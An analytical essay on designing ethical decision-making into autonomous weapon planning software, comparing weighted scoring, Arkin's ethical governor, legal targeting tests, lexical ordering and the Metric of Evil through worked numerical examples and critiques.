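Scoring cannot make up for a missing plan, because the software scores only the plans it has generated. An investigator who read the log afterwards might find that the software had correctly chosen the best plan on its list, but could not tell from the log that a few more seconds of searching would have produced a safer one.

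The bias depends on how the designers arrange the search, so they can also reverse it. They could put a plan to hold fire and keep watching first on every list, much as Kott and colleagues' example includes "no action" among its options. A hurried search would then start from a plan that does not itself hurt anyone, although holding fire could be the wrong choice if an enemy is already attacking the convoy.

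If designers borrowed the urgent mode for a weapon, the cyber agent's exceptional mode could also become the weapon's normal one. Kott and colleagues give a vehicle engaged in combat as their example of an urgent situation. A cyber agent may spend most of its time on a parked vehicle, but a weapon is likely to be in or near combat whenever it considers an attack.

### The weighted sum

When the software has its list of plans, the simplest way to rank them is a weighted sum:

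score = Σ (weight × criterion value)

For each plan, the software multiplies the value on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the products. The criterion values here are amounts rather than ranks, so the plan with the highest score wins.

Someone first has to turn each criterion into a number. Frisk and Johansson, drawing on earlier work by Edvardsson and Hansson, explain why a general aim is not enough for this. Nobody can tell how far a plan achieves "a safer country" until someone has defined "safer" and decided how much safer the country should become and by when. The aim of "protecting civilians" has to be specified in the same way.

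Suppose the patrol aircraft has three plans, which are to finish its survey of the road, to track the truck or to strike it. Leave aside whether anyone has authorised the strike. The designers give each plan a mission value between 0 and 1. For civilian protection, they assume a worst case of 10 casualties and calculate how much of that worst case each plan avoids:

protection = 1 − (expected civilian casualties ÷ worst case)

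The software estimates no casualties from the survey, seven from the strike, and two from tracking, because part of a road that civilians also use would go unchecked for mines. All these numbers are invented. The two weights add up to 1, so a mission weight of 0.4 leaves 0.6 for protection, and the survey scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.80.

| Plan | Mission value | Protection | Score at mission weight 0.4 | Score at mission weight 0.6 | Score at mission weight 0.7 |
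|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Tracking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.76 | **0.74** | 0.73 |
| Strike | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.72 | **0.79** |

A different plan ranks first at each of the three weights. The survey ranks first at any mission weight below 0.5, tracking between 0.5 and 0.625, and the strike above 0.625. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.65, which might seem a small adjustment, would change the aircraft's choice from watching the truck to attacking it.

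### The same weights on a different scale

Suppose another designer raises the software's worst case from 10 casualties to 50, because a market can hold far more than 10 people. The change seems cautious, since the software now allows for a worse disaster. The expected casualties stay at zero, two and seven, and the mission weight stays at 0.4.

| Plan | Protection, worst case 10 | Score | Protection, worst case 50 | Score |
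|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.0 | **0.80** | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Tracking | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.86 | **0.92** |

The strike moves from last place to first, although nobody has changed a weight and the software expects exactly as many casualties as before.

This happens because raising the worst case from 10 to 50 reduces the penalty for each expected casualty from 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06 to 0.6 ÷ 50 = 0.012. In both versions, the strike's higher mission value earns it 0.20 more than the survey. Its seven casualties lower its score by 0.42 in the first version, which is more than it gains, but by only 0.084 in the second.

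The same arithmetic gives an exchange rate between the mission and civilian casualties. The full value of the mission is worth about 7 casualties in the first version and about 33 in the second. Both versions place "60 per cent of the weight on protecting civilians", and an official who heard only that phrase could not tell them apart. A weight can be interpreted only together with the scale of the criterion it multiplies. To keep the original exchange rate on the new scale, the designer would have to cut the mission weight from 0.4 to about 0.12.

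The scale can also shift without anyone deciding to change it, because some software might take its worst case from the worst plan on the current list. If the planner then generated a fourth plan with 50 expected casualties, that plan would score at most 0.4 and have no chance of selection, but it would still stretch the scale enough to put the strike ahead of the survey.

Ranks avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of the Army's matrix. On protection, the survey ranks first, tracking second and the strike third, whether the worst case is 10 or 50. But with ranks, the survey would come first overall at every mission weight below 0.5, and the strike would come first at every weight above it. Tracking, the middle option on both criteria, could never come first outright. The ranks would also be the same if the strike put 7,000 people at risk rather than seven. For software that compares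 plans by expected harm, it seems better to use amounts, fix the scale in advance and publish it with the weights.

### Three places where ethics can enter

Ethical considerations can affect which options the software generates, which of them it removes, and how it scores the rest.

The courses of action a system generates depend on the actions its designers make available, how long the software searches, and the goal itself. Frisk and Johansson observe that the task in decision theory is usually to find efficient means to a given goal, and that an achievable goal may still require a morally impermissible action. If the goal is to destroy the truck while it stands beside the market, every plan the system generates will involve an attack there.

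The wording of a goal matters too. In one of Frisk and Johansson's examples, a commander expects to lose 600 soldiers, and the staff asks whether to plan for saving 200 for certain or for a one-third chance of saving all 600. Both options save 200 on average, but the answer determines which plan the staff develops, so it may never compare the two.

Constraints remove plans after the software generates them and before it compares their scores. A staff can also remove a plan when its lawyer finds that the plan would break the law or the rules of engagement. The cyber agent has a similar rule, which permits it to delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides.

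How scoring accounts for ethics depends on the forecasts as well as on the choice of criteria, weights and scales. If the software predicted two casualties from the strike instead of seven, the strike would score 0.88 on the original scale and rank first at a mission weight of 0.4.

Different people are likely to control these choices. Engineers would write the list of available actions, lawyers might draft the conditions for removing an action, and a commander might set the weights. In the example, a commander might choose a mission weight of 0.4 to keep the aircraft from attacking near the market, but it would attack anyway if an engineer had entered 50 as the default worst case.

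## The view that ethics should limit the options

In the patrol aircraft example, changing the scale of one criterion moved the strike from last place to first. A constraint would prevent this by removing any rule-breaking attack before the options are scored. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, turned this idea into a prototype with funding from the US Army. His *ethical governor* is a separate software component that checks every lethal action a robot proposes and blocks the impermissible ones.

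### Arkin's case for a separate check

Arkin believes that armed forces will deploy autonomous weapons in any case, so engineers should work out how to keep them lawful. He asks engineers to translate existing rules into a form that a computer can apply, not to invent a morality. These rules are the laws of war, which states have already agreed on, and the rules of engagement that commanders issue for each mission.

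Arkin's governor is named after the one on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set limits. Like Watt's, it is independent of the machinery it controls. The robot's other software may propose any attack, but the proposal has to pass through the governor before it reaches the hardware. Engineers could therefore add a governor to robots with different planning software.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that such a machine could treat civilians better than soldiers do. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. That excuse would not apply to a robot, so it "can and should value civilian lives above" its own survival, which they think a human soldier could not easily do. They admit that nothing guarantees a builder would give a robot this priority.

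The argument is convincing about deaths caused by a soldier's fear for his own life, but it does not apply to deaths caused by mistaking a civilian for a fighter. It also leaves out the people a robot may be protecting. Arkin and colleagues would let a robot defend soldiers under attack, so a robot guarding a convoy might still have to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives, even if it gave no weight to its own survival.

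### How the governor works

Each time the robot's control software proposes a lethal action, the governor first converts sensor readings, mission orders and other information into a new set of simple statements, such as "the software has identified the target" or "the target is near a medical facility".

The governor then compares these statements with two lists of rules. *Prohibitions* forbid force in certain conditions, and *obligations* require it. The laws of war supply prohibitions that apply to every mission, and two people have to authorise any change to them. The rules of engagement supply further prohibitions and all the obligations, and these can differ from one mission to the next. If F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions that forbid force and O₁ to Oₙ are the conditions that require it, the governor lets an attack go forward only if

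(no F is true) and (at least one O is true).

A robot with no obligations on its list could never attack anyone. This is stricter than the law, which may permit an attack without requiring it. Arkin and colleagues hold that "permissibility alone is inadequate", partly because an explicit obligation shows who ordered the use of force and why. But an obligation leaves the robot less freedom to hold back. In the prototype, the robot attacks whenever an obligation applies and the attack passes the remaining checks, even if waiting would have worked just as well.

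An attack that satisfies both lists must still pass a proportionality check. The software rejects any way of carrying out the attack that would violate a prohibition and estimates the harm from the others. It then compares the least harmful option with a limit that depends on the target's importance. The search starts with the most effective type of attack and moves to a less effective one only if the expected harm is over the limit, so it may never evaluate a less effective type that would have harmed fewer people.

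If a proposed attack fails a check at any stage, the governor suppresses it and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports the broken rule to the planning software, so that the software or a human commander can look for an alternative. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is designed to ask friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the prototype on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They programmed the aircraft's other software to attack any enemy it had identified, so only the governor could stop an attack.

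In one scenario, the aircraft identifies enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where its orders allow attacks. The simulation classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and a prohibition drawn from the laws of war bars attacks near one. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. Because it checks prohibitions first, it never evaluates the soldiers' importance as a target, so no military advantage could have changed the result.

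In another scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack from the start, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor rejects ways of attacking that would damage the hospital, which the law protects. It also rejects those that would damage the flats, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm. It then finds an option that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

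The governor forbids an attack outright in the cemetery scenario and changes how one is carried out in the convoy scenario, which also shows that an attack can pass every check and still kill civilians. In both scenarios, the program followed its rules when it received correct information. Neither included a comparison with soldiers, so the claim that such a machine could obey the laws of war better than people do still has no experimental support.

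### Identifying the target and its surroundings

The simulated aircraft had the hospital's location. Arkin's group acknowledges that the design assumes targets are identified accurately, with a measure of certainty attached. Arkin replies to doubters that such identification will eventually be possible, and that a robot must not attack if the certainty is too low, although it may try to get a better look.

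This reply covers only cases where the software fails to identify a target, which lead the governor to block the attack. The prohibition in the cemetery scenario takes effect only if the software has a statement that the target is near a cultural landmark, and it won't have one if the sensors and maps miss the cemetery. The designers could require positive evidence that an area contains nothing protected, but the robot would then also refuse many lawful attacks.

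How much this matters depends on where the weapon operates. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, give the example of a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects but operates only underwater, where its use is not necessarily indiscriminate. Arkin's assumption is much easier to accept for that weapon than for one used beside a market.

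### The table of tolerated harm

The prototype uses a table with five levels of military necessity to determine whether the expected harm is acceptable. Arkin's group calls the table's values purely hypothetical.

| Necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If an officer had classed the convoy as level 3 instead of level 2, the software would have allowed medium collateral damage, although the danger to the people nearby would have been the same. At level 5, the table allows even the highest category of harm, so only the prohibitions protect civilians. The legal rule of proportionality has no such exemption for important targets.

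The table therefore weighs civilian harm against the mission, even though the design is supposed to keep ethics out of the scoring. Unlike the weighted sum, it works in steps and can only block an attack, not recommend one. But somebody still has to decide how many deaths count as "low", and in the convoy scenario that number can include the deaths of people in a taxi.

Arkin and colleagues answer this by making people accept responsibility for such choices in advance. Before a mission, a *responsibility advisor*, part of the robot's software, would explain how it establishes military necessity and judges a proportionate response. The operator would have to read and accept each obligation separately. This procedure makes the trade-off visible and identifies who accepted it, but the operator may still have little idea what the table will allow in a street that nobody has seen yet.

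They make a similar reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that using a fully autonomous weapon is unethical because nobody can justly be blamed for a war crime it commits. They say responsibility can be assigned if people explicitly accept it at every stage, including when they write the rules. They also say that the robot must refuse unlawful orders and that only a human may override a prohibition, perhaps if a catastrophe is imminent and after being warned of the consequences.

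Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, objects that operators cannot predict how machines that learn will behave. Arkin and colleagues would therefore keep neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components, and allow changes to the rules only between missions. A neural network could still supply the governor's evidence, so unpredictable behaviour could enter the governor through its inputs.

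### Attacks, plans and goals

The governor checks only lethal actions. If the patrol aircraft abandoned its survey of the road to track the truck, it would endanger civilians, but the governor would allow this without a check because tracking involves no force. It would check the strike on the truck, but not the decision to make destroying the truck a goal.

Checking attacks one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. Suppose a weapon destroys six vehicles in separate attacks, each with a small and acceptable risk to bystanders. A commander who saw all six attacks in one plan might judge the total risk excessive for what the plan would achieve.

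Arkin replies that the governor is only one part of a larger design. In a real system, he would put ethical limits on the control software too, and the governor's reports could lead the planner to reconsider the whole mission. People would also authorise the mission and its obligations beforehand.

That last safeguard is quite valuable for a planning weapon. The patrol aircraft could form a goal of attacking the van based on a guess that its driver is laying a mine, but it could not attack unless an obligation covered the case. The protection depends on how narrowly people write the obligations. If the obligation were "Engage anyone laying a mine on this road", the attack would still depend on the software's guess about what the driver is doing.

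### Legal tests within the targeting cycle

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) builds its constraints into the procedure commanders already use to choose targets. In NATO's six-step version, commanders analyse their goals, then the possible targets, then the available means. They then assign means to targets, carry out the attack and assess the result.

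The model would generate a set of options and discard any aimed directly at unlawful targets. It would predict the results of the others and estimate two quantities for each option, its military advantage (MA) and its incidental harm to civilians (IH). An option would then have to pass five tests:

- **Choice of target.** If several targets offer a similar advantage, the system must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. This comes from Article 57(3) of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.
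- **Proportionality.** IH ÷ MA must not exceed a threshold p.
- **Minimisation.** No other option may have a lower ratio of IH to MA.
- **The commander's goals.** The option must reach the minimum levels the commander has set, for example for military advantage.
- **Treaties.** The option must not use a forbidden weapon or method.

The system uses military advantage to rank the options that pass the tests. It would repeat the tests up to the moment of attack and cancel the attack if an assumption no longer held. That would help with the truck at the market, where the commander's authorisation is based on pictures that are two hours old.

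The threshold p also removes the exemption at the top of Arkin's table, because it limits the harm however important the target is. But the tests interact in ways that can be hard to anticipate. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.4 and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5.

| Option | Advantage | Civilian harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
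| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Option A fails the proportionality test. Option C has the lowest ratio but doesn't meet the commander's requirement. Option B is proportionate and meets the requirement, but it fails the minimisation test because C has a lower ratio. If the software runs the tests side by side, as Zurek and colleagues suggest, no option passes them all. If it applies the commander's requirement first and then compares only the remaining options, it chooses B.

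The minimisation test also makes the final ranking largely redundant, since only options with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage can pass. The option with the lowest ratio does not always do the least harm. An attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2 has a lower ratio than one with an advantage of 4 and a harm of 1, although it does twice as much harm.

Further work could correct these faults in the formulas, but Zurek and colleagues see the main difficulty as estimating advantage and harm. They note that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They suggest writing a formula for each value, or training software on outcomes that people have scored. Either way, the tests would depend on somebody's judgment, and some critics deny that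 a number can express that judgment. Kwik and colleagues describe their system as deliberately optimistic and do not claim that anyone could build all of its modules.

### Weapons that refuse only plainly unlawful attacks

Galliott and Scholz avoid most of these estimates by asking for much less. In a US Air Force journal, they propose "minimally-just" AI, which would only prevent attacks on protected symbols (such as a red cross on a vehicle's roof), protected sites and people signalling surrender. They contrast this with "maximally-just" proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott argues that fear of speculative AI has held back improvements that could make existing weapons more lawful.

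Such a filter does not need a table of tolerated harm or an estimate of military advantage. If engineers add it to a missile that a person has already aimed, and the filter fails to recognize a red cross, the result is no worse than without the filter. It may wrongly stop some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit it by illegally painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Even so, it seems a clear improvement to a weapon that people already use.

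The filter would be far too weak as the main safeguard on a planning weapon. In Arkin's convoy scenario, it should protect the hospital, but it would not protect the people in the taxi or the market beside the truck, because they display no protective symbol. The filter's modest requirements are an advantage only if someone, such as the person aiming the missile, has already considered everyone it does not cover.

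### Judging a whole plan

If checking attacks one by one is not enough, the software could apply its limits to complete plans. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) show how to do this for several ethical principles and test them on two standard dilemmas. In one, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

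| Principle | A plan is permissible only if | Pull the switch? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan would lead to a better final state | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harm | No | No |
| No harm as a means | It does not use harm to reach its goal | Yes | No |
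| Double effect | It passes the deontological and "no harm as a means" tests, has a good goal and no bad one, and does more good than harm | Yes | No |

The "do no harm" principle would rule out nearly every attack that endangers bystanders. The doctrine of double effect is closer to the law of war, and Arkin relies on a version of it. It would forbid shelling a market to draw out fighters who come to help the wounded, because the harm is the means of drawing them out. It might permit a strike on a truck beside the market, where harm to bystanders is a side effect. But the doctrine's last condition requires weighing good outcomes against bad ones, so again somebody has to assign them numbers.

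Lindner and colleagues also explain why checking a plan one step at a time can miss harm. Suppose two steps in a plan each block a hospital's only road, at different places. If the software removes just one of them, the road is still blocked, so neither step seems to cause the harm. The software must remove both to show that the plan causes it. To be sure of finding such cases, it may have to test every combination of steps, and a plan with 20 steps has more than a million combinations.

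Checking the principles that concern causing harm is *co-NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking the utilitarian principle is at least as hard, because the software has to establish that no other reachable outcome would be better. The deontological check is quick because it considers each action separately, but this means it ignores their combined effects.

These results concern the worst case, and short plans may cause no trouble. The method also treats the outcome of each plan as known, which may be a bigger limitation for a weapon, because it would have only forecasts when planning.

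### When every option breaks a rule

Constraints give no guidance if they rule out every option. The governor then withholds force, which is a reasonable default for a weapon, although people may die because the weapon did nothing. An aircraft running out of fuel has no such default, because it will come down somewhere.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed a method for civilian uncrewed aircraft to choose a new plan when their normal plans fail. It uses *lexical ordering*, which ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. People outside the system rank a list of ethical concerns by how serious it is to violate them. A planner then proposes new plans and lists the concerns that each might violate. The software selects the plan whose most serious violation ranks lowest. If two plans tie, it selects the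 one with fewer violations of that rank, and if they still tie, it compares their violations at the next rank down.

In one example, an aircraft is short of fuel and has three places to land. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4 (critical infrastructure), 3 (objects on the ground), 2 (low-flying rule), 1 (own aircraft) |
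| Field with people in it | 5 (people), 2 (low-flying rule) |
| Empty public road | 4 (critical infrastructure), 2 (low-flying rule) |

The software rejects the field with people because only that option has a violation at rank 5. The other two tie at rank 4. The field with power lines has a violation at rank 3 and the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

Because the order is explicit, Dennis and colleagues could check mathematically that the program follows it. They applied *model checking*, which explores every state a program can reach, to another scenario, in which an intruding aircraft stays on a collision course. They confirmed that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every remaining plan violated one at least as serious. The check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property.

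Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Their proof does not show that the planner has labelled each plan correctly, or that people have ranked the concerns well. *Formal Raising* (2026) continues this line of work by making the order of priorities configurable and adding explanations of how the system resolves conflicts, but somebody still has to choose the order.

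The method checks whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly, which is a serious gap for a weapon. If the patrol aircraft could not continue its survey, tracking the truck (two expected casualties) and striking it (seven) would rank equally on "do not harm people". If the next criterion were mission value, the system would choose the strike. Dennis and colleagues assumed that their aircraft would operate only in civilian settings, where a plan that harms people should be a rare last resort.

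### The cost of a strict order

Designers could close this gap by ranking plans by the expected number of civilian casualties, with the success of the mission as the tie-breaker. Then two casualties would always beat seven. But so would any smaller difference. Suppose a weapon has two plans for protecting a convoy:

| Plan | Expected civilian casualties | Chance that the convoy arrives safely |
|---|---|---|
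| A | 0.010 | 95% |
| B | 0.009 | 10% |

A strict lexical order ranks B first, even though B carries a high chance of losing the convoy and reduces expected casualties by only one-thousandth of a person, which is probably far smaller than the error in the forecast. A weighted sum that scored the convoy's chance of safety from 0 to 1 would rank B first only if it gave each expected casualty more than 850 times the weight of a certain safe arrival. If the difference in casualties were ten times smaller, that threshold would be 8,500, and no finite weight can reproduce a strict order in every case.

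Exact ties are also rare when the criterion is an estimate with several decimal places. The software would therefore hardly ever reach the second criterion, and the mission would have almost no effect on the ranking.

The obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose the designers treat any gap of less than 0.05 expected casualties as a tie, and the weapon has three plans:

| Plan | Expected civilian casualties | Chance that the convoy arrives safely |
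|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00 | 50% |
| Y | 0.04 | 70% |
| Z | 0.08 | 90% |

Y ties with X on casualties and beats it on the convoy's safety. Z beats Y in the same way. But X beats Z, because the 0.08 gap in casualties between them is too large to ignore. Each plan loses to another, so the software has no best plan to choose.

Fixed bands avoid the circle. If the designers put plans with fewer than 0.05 expected casualties in one band and plans with 0.05 to 0.10 in the next, X and Y share the better band and the software chooses Y. But the software now prefers a plan at 0.049 to one at 0.051 however much safer the second is for the convoy, so a trivial difference can still decide the choice at the edge of a band. The designers must also choose the width of the bands. A wider band lets the software accept more risk to civilians for a safer convoy, so by choosing the width they decide how much the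 convoy's safety is worth in civilian lives.

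## The view that ethics should be weighed in the score

People who would weigh ethics in the score would have the software give each kind of wrong a weight, add up the weighted wrongs in each plan and compare the totals. They prefer to state openly how much a mission counts against civilian lives, rather than leave that trade-off hidden in the width of a band.

The main argument for this view is that a filter cannot distinguish lesser wrongs from greater ones. If every plan breaks a rule, the filter blocks them all, and if several plans pass, it treats them as equally good. In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) consider a commander who must act even though every available action may have bad ethical consequences. That commander needs to know which action is least bad.

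The argument is somewhat weaker for a weapon, which can often hold fire, but doing nothing can also lead to deaths, so it is one of the wrongs to compare.

One objection to a weighted sum is that it allows any harm to be outweighed. If the other plans do enough harm, a plan that deliberately kills civilians may get the lowest total, even though the law forbids it whatever the alternatives. A model from 1991 avoids this by setting one limit that can't be traded off.

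### Justice against loyalty

In *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Nelson (1991) applied decision analysis to military ethics. Decision analysis is a method of breaking a choice down into objectives and working out how much of one the decision-maker would give up to get more of another. Nelson, an Air Force lieutenant, was writing about human officers, but a weapon that plans would have to make the same trade-offs.

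Nelson's hierarchy divides the general aim of living morally into justice and loyalty to the state. Justice covers preserving human life and a just social order. Loyalty covers obeying the law and one's superiors. It also covers professional competence, because an incompetent plan does not serve the state.

An *indifference curve* is a line on a graph that joins all the combinations of two values that a decision-maker finds equally good, so it shows how they would trade one for the other. Suppose an officer would accept one more accidental civilian death for every 10-point gain in national security, on some agreed scale. The curve is then straight, and its slope gives the ratio between the two weights in a weighted sum. If the officer demanded a larger gain for each further death than for the last, the line would bend, and no fixed pair of weights on those amounts could reproduce it.

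Nelson lets officers weigh accidental deaths among enemy civilians against preserving a just social order, but rules out any decision that involves killing civilians intentionally. The law of war is similar, since it treats distinction as a limit and proportionality as a comparison. A designer can therefore use a filter for some wrongs and weights for others.

The thesis does not supply the weights. Nelson says that defining a full scoring function would be complex, and tests the hierarchy on a historical decision instead. On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers left England to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany. The raid cut German production of bearings by 67 per cent, but 60 of the bombers went missing. The commander could attack again at once, or wait until fighters could escort the bombers all the way.

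Waiting does better on justice because it saves airmen's lives, while attacking at once does better on loyalty because it would do more damage to the German war economy. Nelson draws two possible sets of indifference curves, one favouring waiting and the other attacking, and then supposes that the commander prefers to wait, as the Americans did.

This example is a weak test of the hierarchy. Nelson did not measure anyone's indifference curves, so the hierarchy would have fitted the opposite decision just as well. The example also assumes that daylight bombing was accurate enough that civilian casualties could be ignored, which removes the trade-off that matters most for a weapon near a market.

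Nelson says officers should weigh justice against loyalty carefully, while a soldier in a trench, who knows much less, may obey any order that is not obviously wrong. This raises another problem for a planning weapon, because out of radio contact it would have to make an officer's decision, possibly with no more information than the soldier has.

### The Metric of Evil

About twenty years later, the US Army paid for a model that did have numbers. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes the *Metric of Evil*, which the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed from an Army proposal and which Reed helped to build. It compares two courses of action and reports which is less evil, where evil means harm that the actor intended or could have anticipated. Its first purpose was to advise commanders, but Reed and Jones also saw it as a step towards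 robots that make ethical judgments.

The user estimates 27 consequences of each action, including deaths, injuries, unemployment, destroyed buildings and broken treaties. The software then calculates

E = Σ (nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ)

where nᵢ is the amount of consequence i, mᵢ is a number for how far the actor intended it, and wᵢ is its weight. The exponent F adjusts the effect of intention. The exponent D determines how quickly the evil grows as the amount of harm grows. If D is 1, a hundred deaths count a hundred times as much as one. If D is 0.5, the software takes the square root, so a hundred deaths count only ten times as much as one.

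To set these values, the developers asked 35 experts to compare the actions of different groups in four historical cases, including the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 and the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Twenty of the experts were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or civilian staff, and the rest were religious professionals or academics. The developers began with assumed weights and adjusted them step by step until the model's agreement with the experts stopped improving.

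They did this twice, first requiring every consequence to keep some weight and then allowing weights to fall to zero. The model agreed better with the experts the second time.

| | Every consequence keeps some weight | Weights may fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Enemy fighters killed | 2% | 0% |
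| Enemy fighters captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| The other 22 consequences together | 57% | 0% |
| Exponent D | 0.85 | 0.5 |

According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil*, a summary of the project, one version of the calibrated model agreed with the experts about as well as the human raters did. But the values that produced this agreement would be a poor guide to action.

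Civilian deaths outweighed everything else so heavily that the model gave little basis for choosing between two plans that would kill the same number of civilians. Some of the other weights are hard to defend. The model gave no weight to wounding civilians and scored capturing an enemy fighter as worse than killing one. Few experts can have believed this. It is more likely an accident of fitting so many weights to so few cases, and Reed and Jones say that four cases and 35 experts cannot support strong generalisations.

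The square root has a worse effect, because it makes the first death count for much more than later ones. Going from no deaths to one adds 1 to the sum before weighting, and so does going from 100 deaths to 121, because their square roots are 10 and 11. Software using this formula would strongly favor plans that kill nobody, but if a plan was already expected to kill 100 people, it would count 21 more deaths as no worse than the first.

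Reed and colleagues concluded that the experts had apparently asked only whether an action was meant to kill civilians. That question is little help in choosing between two lawful attacks that each put bystanders at risk, though it may be a reasonable way to judge historical atrocities.

The weights also depended heavily on the cases. When Reed and colleagues refitted the formula to six new scenarios, the share of the weight given to civilian casualties fell to 51 per cent, while the share given to the destruction of the actor's own essential facilities rose from zero to about 40 per cent. Intention mattered much less. A weapon using the first set of weights would therefore have failed to match many of the experts' answers to the new scenarios.

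Even with better weights, the model would only rank actions against each other, and Reed and Jones point out that the less evil of two actions may still be impermissible. A filter could remove impermissible actions before the ranking. Reed and Jones also note that the model gives no reasons for its answers. A commander might distrust it for that reason, but a robot would carry out the result, so errors would matter even more. The developers did not consider the model suitable for practical use.

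### Four principles instead of 27 consequences

Reed and colleagues designed their next model, the *Relative Ethical Violation* model, to compare broken principles rather than amounts of harm. They took principles from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross, medical ethics, American guidance on the law of armed conflict, and the Catholic Church's teaching on just war. A principle scored 1 point for each of the first two sources it appeared in and 2 points for each of the two military ones. The model used the four principles that scored more than 3 of the 6 possible points.

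| Principle | Score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | 6 | Avoid harming civilians, especially on purpose |
| Proportionality | 5 | Do not cause damage far in excess of what the aggressor caused |
| Necessity | 4 | Use force only if it is militarily necessary and peaceful means have failed |
| Prospect of success | 4 | Do not inflict harm for a lost cause |

Two of these terms do not have their usual legal meanings here. Proportionality in law compares civilian harm with military advantage, but in the model it compares all the damage with the original aggression, so soldiers' deaths can count too. Necessity in the model includes the idea that force is a last resort.

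The selection method favours principles that appear on many lists, which are not necessarily the most important ones. The authority to order an attack scored 3 points and narrowly missed being selected. A weapon that used the four selected principles would therefore have the same gap as the patrol aircraft, whose score did not account for whether anyone had authorised the task.

For two courses of action A and B, the model calculates

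ΔV = Σ wⱼ (vBⱼ − vAⱼ)

where vAⱼ and vBⱼ are the extent to which A and B violate principle j, and wⱼ is that principle's weight. In other words, it adds up B's weighted violations and subtracts A's. According to the published rule, the model then recommends A if the result is negative and B if it is positive. This appears to be the wrong way round, because a negative result means that B does less wrong. The examples below use the corrected rule.

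### The six scenarios

To find the weights, Reed and colleagues wrote six scenarios, one for each pair of principles. Each scenario offers two courses of action, each of which violates one principle of the pair. They based the scenarios on real events but named the countries after colours, avoiding red and blue because of their associations.

| Scenario and historical basis | Option A and what it violates | Option B and what it violates |
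|---|---|---|
| Submarine blockade (Japan, 1945) | End the blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity |
| Border village (Kashmir) | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
| Stabilisation (Afghanistan) | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
| Archipelago (Falklands War, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
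| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45) | Surrender: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| Captured ship's crew (SS *Mayaguez*, 1975) | Military rescue: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

An online survey then asked people which of two actions was ethically preferable. They could call either one clearly or somewhat preferable, or answer that neither was. Of the 141 respondents, 51 classified themselves as having military training or experience, 35 as having expertise in the humanities or related work, and 55 as non-experts. They spent an average of about 17 minutes on the six scenarios.

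Reed and colleagues tried 625 combinations of weights and refined the best one. The weights that agreed most closely with the 86 experts were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

The border scenario shows how the model uses them. Soldiers from Purple have occupied a village in a province that Green controls, and will not let the inhabitants leave. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Green can recapture the village in two ways.

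| | Ground assault on the village | Air strike on a base in Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | About 700 | None |
| Combatant casualties | About 65 | 5,000 |
| Cultural or historical sites destroyed or damaged | 2 | 10 |
| Essential facilities destroyed or damaged | None mentioned | 5 |
| Other effects | | Purple is likely to see it as a dangerous escalation |

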